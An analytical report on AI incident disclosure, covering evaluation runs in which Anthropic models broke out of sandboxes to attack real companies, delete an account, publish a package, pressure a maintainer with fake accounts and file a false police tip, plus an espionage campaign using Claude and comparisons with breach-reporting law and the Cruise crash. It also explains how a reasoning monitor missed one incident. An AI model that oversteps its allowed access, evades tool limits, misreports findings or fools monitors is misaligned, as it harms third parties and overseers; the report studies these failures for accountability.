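The transcript's eight failed attempts to quit were a very clear warning. A simple search for runs that would not end might have found this one in January, without anyone having to work out whether the model was online. Discovery came seven months later, so a reporting deadline that ran from discovery would not have started until August.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

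After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search about 3,400-fold, to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies whether models have dangerous abilities, and transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. They also included logs from training tasks and from subagents, the helper agents that a model gives parts of its work to.

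The search began with a filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent of the total. Claude then reviewed all of them and found the four known incidents again, but no others that Anthropic considered at least as severe.

People could not have done the second stage by hand. At ten minutes per transcript, one reader would need about 770 working years to get through 9.2 million transcripts. Ten minutes would also be far too little for the ones that matter. The runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run.

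The four incidents comprise seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, that is one in 1.3 million of those Claude reviewed and one in 69 million of the whole collection. The filter is very hard to check because incidents are so rare. It set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. If just one in 100 million of those contained an incident, there would be four or five more, about as many as Anthropic has found. Someone who read a random million of the rejected transcripts would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

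Confidence in the result therefore depends mostly on the filter's logic, which is fairly good because an agent can hardly break into an outside computer without an address appearing somewhere in what it types or reads. The search also found the four known incidents again, but this is less reassuring because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search and all four came from one partner's environment.

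The filter could still miss an intrusion if the stored record was incomplete or if the agent reached the outside machine under a name that looked internal. It would also tend to miss incidents within the developer's own network, such as when OpenAI's agents turned to the company's research systems in July.

The second stage has a different weakness, because an AI reviewer can be misled by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Claude did identify the same incident in the large search, so AI reviewers do not always make this mistake. They are most likely to make it when the model has convinced itself of something false.

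### How the account changed

| | 30 July | 31 August | 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Three | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April | No date | January |
| What Opus 4.7 did to the real company | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | No details | Also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted a user account |
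| Systems that installed Mythos 5's package | 15, one of them a security company's scanner | No details | 15, all of them probably security companies' scanners |
| Cause | "Closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | An operational failure and two alignment problems, on preliminary evidence | The same misconfiguration, with "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models |

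The number of incidents in the middle column is open to question. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the discovery of the January case to August. If that is right, Anthropic already knew of four incidents when it wrote about three on 31 August. It may have left out the fourth so that it could notify the affected party first, which would be a good reason, but readers of the August post could not tell that the count was about to change.

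The Opus 4.7 case now looks worse than it did in July, and the Mythos 5 case looks milder. In July Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 case as the most serious of the three, but mentioned only that the model had taken credentials and gained access to data. Deleting an account is a different kind of harm, because the company has to restore something as well as change its passwords. Anthropic may have told the company about the deletion privately before September. The model also found user accounts in the company's system with names that suggested a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. They may have come from the other three runs against the same company. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, so the package probably never reached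 an ordinary programmer's computer.

The biggest change was in Anthropic's explanation of why the models had attacked real systems. In July it argued that they took the systems for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably a reasonable belief for a model whose instructions ruled out internet access. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 and the internal research model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. On 31 August Anthropic wrote, less confidently, that the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing this. On 9 September it withdrew the claim, adding that it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

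Anthropic's tests give good grounds for the retraction. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had seen during the incident, without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so while pursuing the task.

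In another test, the researchers edited what the model had just seen and restarted the run from that point. When they added evidence of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, in some 45 per cent of replays. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. If a sincere mistake fully explained the model's behaviour, the weaker evidence should have changed what it did as well as what it wrote.

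In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. It wrote cautiously that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

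The Opus 4.7 incident best fits the July explanation. The model identified the company as real but assumed that the attack was permitted. When researchers added a notice to the company's system prohibiting access, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. An explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced it to zero. Clearer instructions from Anthropic or Irregular would probably have prevented the incident, so it was at least partly an operational failure.

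The July account of the cause was therefore more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It has searched its training data for a root cause of the biased reasoning and has not found a single one. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade the test results and could not check all of the grades by hand, and the replays do not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Still, a company has little reason to invent a finding that its products behaved worse than it first claimed, so the revised account deserves more trust than the original.

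Anthropic blames the error on its wish to disclose quickly. This only partly excuses the error, because Anthropic could have published the dates, the models and the damage on 30 July without giving an opinion on the cause. Instead, it cited the operational explanation in a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It did say that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update any details that changed.

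### METR's review and faster detection

On 9 September Anthropic also announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR may read transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if work had begun on the day of the announcement. The term can be extended if both sides agree, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

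These terms are much broader than those METR had with OpenAI. With access to other transcripts, METR could test whether the search of 481 million transcripts missed anything, which nobody outside Anthropic could otherwise do. Interviews with staff could also establish when people at the company first knew about each incident.

Searching old transcripts is a slow way to learn of an incident. In August Anthropic described a new classifier, a program that monitors evaluations as they run for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents in tests. A developer with a system like this could learn of an incident within minutes and would have much less to reconstruct. Somebody still has to respond properly to the alert, as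 OpenAI's handling of its warning on 27 June showed.

Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, monitor the model's reasoning and network traffic throughout, and tell the model plainly what it may not touch. Testers should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. They should also confirm that the model can complete the task, because two of the four incidents began after the model lost access to its target.

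### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports a different group of cases that Anthropic considered much less serious. It sorts them into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

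Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly because the organisations had asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that a model had sent forms, including 20 incomplete visa applications, to an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The applications are false records in a government system, and the officials could not have known that no applicant existed, though they are probably only a nuisance to a visa office.

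More is known about the false police tip because the police spoke publicly about it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, describes Claude as posing as a person who knew something about the case.

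Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, which reported the incident before Anthropic published its own report. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Most of the delay came before detection, but notification was slow too. In July, Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying its incidents. This time it took at least a week, although the police were the only obvious recipient and were easy to contact.

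The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also objected to the mistake itself, saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. That was luck, because Anthropic had no control over what the police would do with it.

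Anthropic believes that all the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and are significantly less severe than the July and September incidents in terms of alignment and security. This may well be correct by its own measure, which is based on what the behaviour reveals about the model and how much damage it did. But the police were judging whether a company whose software had interfered in a murder inquiry told them promptly, so a low severity rating does not resolve their complaint. The rating may help explain the delay, if Anthropic dealt first with the cases it considered serious.

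The tip also shows a limit of the September search. The tip was 53 days old when Anthropic reported finding no other cases of similar or worse severity. It is unclear whether the run was among the 481 million transcripts. If it was, the first filter would have helped little, because the model was supposed to use the web and nearly every transcript from that task would have contained a web address. The reviewer would then have had to recognise that one of many submitted forms was a false statement to the police. Even if it did, a search for severe break-ins could reasonably have ranked the case too low to report.

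Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This should prevent a repeat in testing, but it makes the tests less realistic. The change does not cover the cases that arose when Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

### The UK AI Security Institute's report

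In another case the evaluator reported before the developer. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. It reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and published an incident report on 4 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), agents in ten of the runs acted against real people or organisations, with Mythos 5 responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and it accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In the worst run, according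 to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic mentioned the incident on 31 August but did not publish its own analysis until 23 October, 80 days after AISI's report. AISI's technical findings, published the same day in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), support Anthropic's change of mind about the cause of the earlier incidents. In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

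## Outside attackers using Claude: the espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, hackers outside Anthropic deliberately used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software, to attack real organisations. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody had meant the models to do this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the attempts succeeded.

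Anthropic had good records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, but the damage was on other people's computers. While the attackers were still active, the company had to decide when to warn organisations that might not know about the intrusion.

### Ten days in September

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress on 17 December that one of Anthropic's automated systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm, and that staff began investigating immediately (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

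Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the attackers were well resourced and had worked hard to avoid being noticed. Two weeks was still much less than the months Anthropic later took to notice break-ins by its own models, probably because automated systems were already checking customers' activity for misuse.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the full extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. In its report, Anthropic does not give the number of accounts it banned or the dates of the first ban, the first warning and the first contact with an authority. It also does not say whether it warned all of the roughly 30 targets or only those the attackers had got into. An organisation breached on the first day could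 therefore have waited anywhere from a few days to about three and a half weeks for a warning.

It is also unclear which governments knew. Anthropic refers only to "relevant authorities". At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company, and Graham offered to follow up. Another member asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, can see when someone misuses an AI tool in this way, but Graham was not familiar with the specifics. Anthropic may still have told them, since Graham works on research, not liaison with agencies. Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, so the authorities that most urgently needed the information may have been outside the United States.

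The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 26 November to request testimony. Its letter correctly distinguished the roughly 30 targets from the several that were compromised. Other accounts blurred this distinction. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, lists a series of operations ending in data theft "at approximately 30 entities", which a reader could take to mean that the group stole data from all of them.

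### What the developer sees and what the victim sees

Anthropic writes that it can see only how people use Claude, but this gave it a lot of information about the campaign. It had the accounts, the prompts, the tool calls (the model's requests to run other programs, such as network scanners) and at least some of what those programs returned. From this it estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude also kept organised notes for the attackers on the services, passwords and data it had found.

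Those notes were not reliable evidence of a break-in. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the attempts succeeded. An investigator who counted every success Claude claimed would also have reported too many victims to the authorities.

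Anthropic says that its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, but doesn't say how. Private data returned from a victim's database would be much better evidence than Claude's own summary. The victim can check more directly by looking at its login records to see whether a stolen password worked.

The count could also be too low. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Unless those teams also used Claude, Anthropic could not see what they did. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a user account in the victim's system so that the attackers could return. Banning the attackers from Claude would leave that account in place, and only the victim could find and remove it.

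| Question | What Anthropic could see | What a victim could see |
|---|---|---|
| Who was attacked? | The targets that the operators gave Claude | Scans and login attempts on its own systems, if anyone noticed them |
| Did the break-in work? | Claude's claims, some of them false, and the results of its tool calls | Login and server records |
| What did the attackers take? | Data that passed through Claude | Records of data leaving, and what each stolen file contained |
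| Are they still inside? | Little or nothing after the handover to other teams | Unfamiliar accounts and active connections |
| Who was responsible? | Patterns across about 30 targets | Usually only the traces left on its own systems |

The developer has the advantage in the last row. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, and that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. A single victim would have had trouble seeing any of this. Klein also said that other evidence could not be made public, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution.

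In the first few days, a developer in Anthropic's position could therefore give an authority a list of known targets, the times of the attacks and the accounts involved. It would have to mark most of the successes as unconfirmed and could say little about what the attackers had taken. Even the victims may be slow to establish that. SC Media noted after the report came out that victims may need to complete their own investigations before commenting publicly.

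### Watching the attackers or warning the victims

A developer has good reasons to investigate quietly at first. A ban alerts attackers, who can then open new accounts or switch to another company's model, and the developer loses its only view of what they are doing. Switching is realistic, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Warning victims can also alert the attackers, for example when a victim suddenly resets its passwords.

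A developer that first identifies all the accounts can close them together and give each victim a fuller list of what to look for. It has time to rule out any break-ins that Claude wrongly reported, so that companies' security staff don't investigate them. The authorities also have a better chance of working out who is responsible.

Delays in reporting harm the victims, and in this campaign an organisation warned even a day after the attack began could easily have lost its data already. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and start exploring the victim's network, and another two to six hours to copy and sort a database. The attackers themselves needed to spend only minutes on each stage.

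The developer is also in a more awkward position than a security company watching an intruder. If Anthropic had left an account running to learn more, its own product would have kept attacking people. That is hard to justify once the developer has confirmed that the activity is malicious.

Anthropic's description suggests a compromise: it accepted that early bans might alert the group, and it sent warnings before it knew the full extent of the campaign. Without dates, it is impossible to tell how good this compromise was. The answer depends largely on the words "as appropriate", which could mean that Anthropic warned every organisation at risk within hours, or that it held some warnings back at investigators' request.

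The need for secrecy is a much better reason to delay publication than to delay a private warning. A developer can call a victim, explain that the investigation is continuing and ask it to respond discreetly. The developer has even less reason to delay the call once it has banned the accounts it knows about. Anthropic published its account about seven weeks after the ten days ended. If it had already warned all the victims, the delay in publishing probably did them little harm. But defenders elsewhere lost time they could have used to prepare for similar attacks.

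### A correction and a complaint about missing detail

Anthropic published a short summary on its website along with the full report. In the summary, it wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, 14 November, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The first version was wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The error affected one of Anthropic's main reasons for calling the campaign new, that human hackers could not have worked so fast. The argument still holds, because several requests per second is faster than a person can type. But Anthropic could have counted the requests in its own records, without relying on a victim's account or guessing from Claude's notes, and it had had two months to do so. The mistake looks like a drafting error that a better investigation would not have prevented.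 Anthropic handled the correction well, adding a dated note at the foot of the page that gives both the old and new wording.

Security researchers had a more serious complaint about the report's lack of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses or file names, that defenders can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report offered nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene and where the model had failed.

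Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other frontier AI developers.

This answers only part of the complaint. Private sharing gets the information to large companies that can block an attacker for many others, and it keeps the attacker from learning what investigators have found. It does not help an organisation that has no such agreement and that Anthropic had not identified as a target. After the handover, other teams could have used the same infrastructure against organisations that never appeared in Claude's records. By November the attackers had probably abandoned many of the addresses they used in September, so publishing those addresses would have revealed less to them,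 and defenders could still have searched their old logs for matches.

To answer Easterly's questions, Anthropic would have had to publish examples of prompts, code and failures rather than indicators, and some of those examples could help other attackers. It could more safely have published figures, such as how many of Claude's claimed successes were false.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains much more information for defenders, including indicators such as attackers' internet addresses and domains for many of the cases. The Associated Press noted in a story carried by WDBO that Anthropic had also included snippets of malicious code and prompts.

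The case closest to the 2025 sequence involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. Anthropic detected and banned their accounts, added measures to catch them if they returned, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. Anthropic again gives no dates for these steps. In one attack, the suspected affiliates went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

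The attackers also broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This complicates the duty to warn, because the AI developer may know which company the attackers entered but not whose data it held. In practice, the provider would have to investigate and then tell those customers itself.

Some attackers use stolen access keys, which let software use Claude at the key owner's expense. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. Even afterwards, Anthropic could only estimate that the hacker stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data. Because the account in such cases belongs to a victim, the developer has to cut off a paying customer to stop the attack, and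 that customer is also one of the first parties it needs to warn.

Anthropic does not always say that it warned victims. In its account of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, it mentions bans and extra monitoring. In the report's introduction, it adds that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not mention sharing it with the organisations attacked. Sometimes a ban comes too late to prevent the harm. A consultant used Claude to help build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the account did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with other models.

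OpenAI's reports offer less to compare, because the case studies in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), concern scams, online targeting and covert influence campaigns, not break-ins. OpenAI's earlier *Cyber Operation* (2025) does show how a developer can learn what happened outside its own product. It describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account had been registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI had the address in its records but needed outside reporting to connect it with real attacks.

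Most misuse never appears in a public report. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 15 a week. A law that required a report for every such ban would produce many filings from Anthropic alone, most of them about people who may never have broken into anything. But a law that required reports only after proof of a successful intrusion would produce too few, because the developer often cannot get that proof without the victim's help.

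## Older rules for staged reports: data breaches and the Cruise crash

Companies often have to report data breaches before they can prove what happened, so the main laws let them file a short first report and add details later. This works only if the first report includes what the company already knows. In October 2023, the driverless-car company Cruise left the most serious fact about a crash out of its first report, which it filed almost eleven hours after a manager had told colleagues that fact. Cruise later agreed to pay $2 million in federal penalties.

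### European rules: GDPR and NIS2

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify its data protection authority. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, also exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that misses the deadline must explain why when it reports.

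The first notice covers the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, writes in his guide *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* that estimates are enough at first, and that an organisation should not delay the notice because it lacks precise figures. It can supply missing information in phases, provided it does so "without undue further delay". Helbing also advises organisations to mention in the first notice that more will follow. Otherwise the authority may mistake a partial account for a complete one.

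The regulation's *Chapter IV Controller and processor* also requires organisations to document the facts of every breach, its effects and what they did about it, so that the authority can check whether they complied. If a fact is missing from the first notice, these records can help the authority find out whether the organisation knew it at the time.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and digital services, has more stages. Under the text reproduced by Springlex (2022), an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Where applicable, the warning indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it must send a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact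 and any available indicators of compromise.

The final report is due a month after the notification. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation files a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of the organisation dealing with the incident, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the directive. The European Union's staged schedule for general-purpose AI is similar.

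According to the recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, an early warning should include only the information needed to alert the authorities. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, accepts one before the organisation can define the impact, and even when the incident may turn out not to be significant. The authority or the national response team should reply within 24 hours where possible. This gives organisations a reason to report early, since they may get help while they can still use it.

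### American rules: the SEC and CIRCIA

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted its rule in 2023 to inform investors. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

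The SEC's rule is stricter about missing facts. A company that does not yet have a required fact must say so in the filing, then file an amendment within four business days of obtaining it. Investors can therefore treat a filing without such a statement as complete. A company that knows a required fact and leaves it out has misled them, and cannot later excuse the omission by saying that first reports are provisional.

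The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure in the United States to report a qualifying incident to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They will also have to send supplementary reports when they obtain substantial new or different information, until they tell CISA that the incident is over and resolved.

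These duties are not yet in force. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

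The first CIRCIA reports may be shorter than CISA originally proposed. At public meetings on the rule, some participants warned that the reports would bring together sensitive details of companies' system designs and unrepaired weaknesses. CISA acknowledged the concern and referred to the supplementary reports. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agency will still require reports quickly but may ask for less in them. That would be sensible, since responders rarely need a full description of the victim's network in the first three days.

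| Rule | Clock starts when the organisation | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours | Missing facts in phases, without undue further delay |
| NIS2 | Becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Notification at 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| SEC | Decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Amendment within four business days of obtaining a missing fact |
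| CIRCIA (pending) | Reasonably believes a qualifying incident has occurred | 72 hours | Supplementary reports until the incident is resolved |

All four rules place the duty mainly on the organisation that suffered the breach. In the invented case, the parcel company would normally have to file the GDPR notice for the stolen customer file, and its 72 hours could hardly start before Norland telephoned on 28 March. Legislators writing AI rules can copy the stages from these rules, but they need a separate duty for a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system.

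### What Cruise knew, hour by hour

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its systems did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The driver who first hit her fled.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's response to the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The timeline is still good evidence because most of it comes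 from time-stamped messages, but the firm's conclusions about motive need more caution.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm, 2 October | The crash |
| Within 15 minutes | Cruise contractors begin to arrive; one later reports seeing blood and skin two to three car lengths from the stopped car |
| 12:53 am, 3 October | Cruise posts a press statement that does not mention the dragging |
| 2:14 am | The car's full video becomes available, but staff receive no alert |
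| 3:45 am | The director of systems integrity tells a staff channel that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 am | A meeting of more than 100 people discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive an alert that the full video is ready |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the press statement |
| 10:30 am | Cruise briefs the road safety regulator NHTSA by video call |
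| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files its first written report, without the dragging |

For about six hours, Cruise had evidence of the dragging that almost nobody understood. The contractor had photographed the scene, but his instructions were to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believes this was to protect the woman's privacy. The full video was ready by 2:14 am, but Cruise's system alerted staff only after processing all the car's data. AI developers can be in the same position for much longer. Anthropic had a transcript of its model's January 2026 break-in for seven months before anyone noticed it.

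At 3:45 am the director of systems integrity worked out from remote-monitoring data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped underneath. He posted this in a channel with 77 employees. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and members of the legal team, had received the information before Cruise's meetings with officials later that day.

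One statement Cruise gave reporters began as an honest mistake and became misleading. At 12:16 am, communications staff drafted a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." They did not know this was wrong. Senior members of the communications team learned that morning that the car had moved again, but staff kept giving reporters the same line into the afternoon.

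### Three reports to NHTSA

Cruise's staff prepared for the call with NHTSA at 9:05 am. According to notes of the meeting, a deputy general counsel thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to show the full video and wait for questions. If NHTSA asked why the car had moved, they would say that Cruise was investigating and had only a preliminary analysis. During the call, a poor internet connection kept making the video freeze or go blank. NHTSA's officials did not see the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

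The written report was due within a day of Cruise learning of the crash. NHTSA's form required a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who says he did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to the deputy general counsel, another lawyer who had been on the call, and the communications director. The final version had small changes, such as "deflecting the pedestrian" in place of "launching the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

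Cruise then had to file an updated report on the tenth day. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal checked the incident database, saw no updates and reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise's procedures did not require a lawyer to review this decision, and there is no evidence that one did. By then Forbes had published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel dates the second report to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates it to 11 October.

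Cruise finally described the dragging in a third report on 3 November, 32 days after the crash. GM had urged it to, and Cruise's chief legal officer had told staff to make the report complete. One Cruise lawyer had thought this unnecessary because the facts would appear in an upcoming recall report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging.

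Cruise's best defence is that it sent NHTSA the full video 57 minutes before it filed the first report. NHTSA did learn of the dragging from the video, and a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have sent it. But NHTSA had to find this most important fact for itself, after a briefing and alongside a report that left it out. A developer would create a similar problem if it gave an authority thousands of transcripts without saying which one recorded the break-in.

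Some employees also argued that the form asked only about the collision. This argument is weak because the instructions explicitly required post-crash details. Quinn Emanuel, the company's own law firm, rejected it.

### A fact not yet known and a known fact left out

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise could not have fully explained why the car had moved. Its engineers had a preliminary analysis, and the outside consultants' report on the root cause is dated 12 December. A first report could properly have left the cause open, but it should have included the dragging, which the company already knew about. Cruise needed to add only one sentence, saying that the car had stopped, then moved about 20 feet with the woman underneath, and that the company was investigating why. The team had prepared a very similar answer for the call with NHTSA, in case somebody asked.

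NHTSA based its case on the same distinction, asserting that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed each of the first two reports. In the September 2024 settlement, Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also agreed to submit a plan for improving its crash reports, and to give NHTSA regular information about its operations for at least two years.

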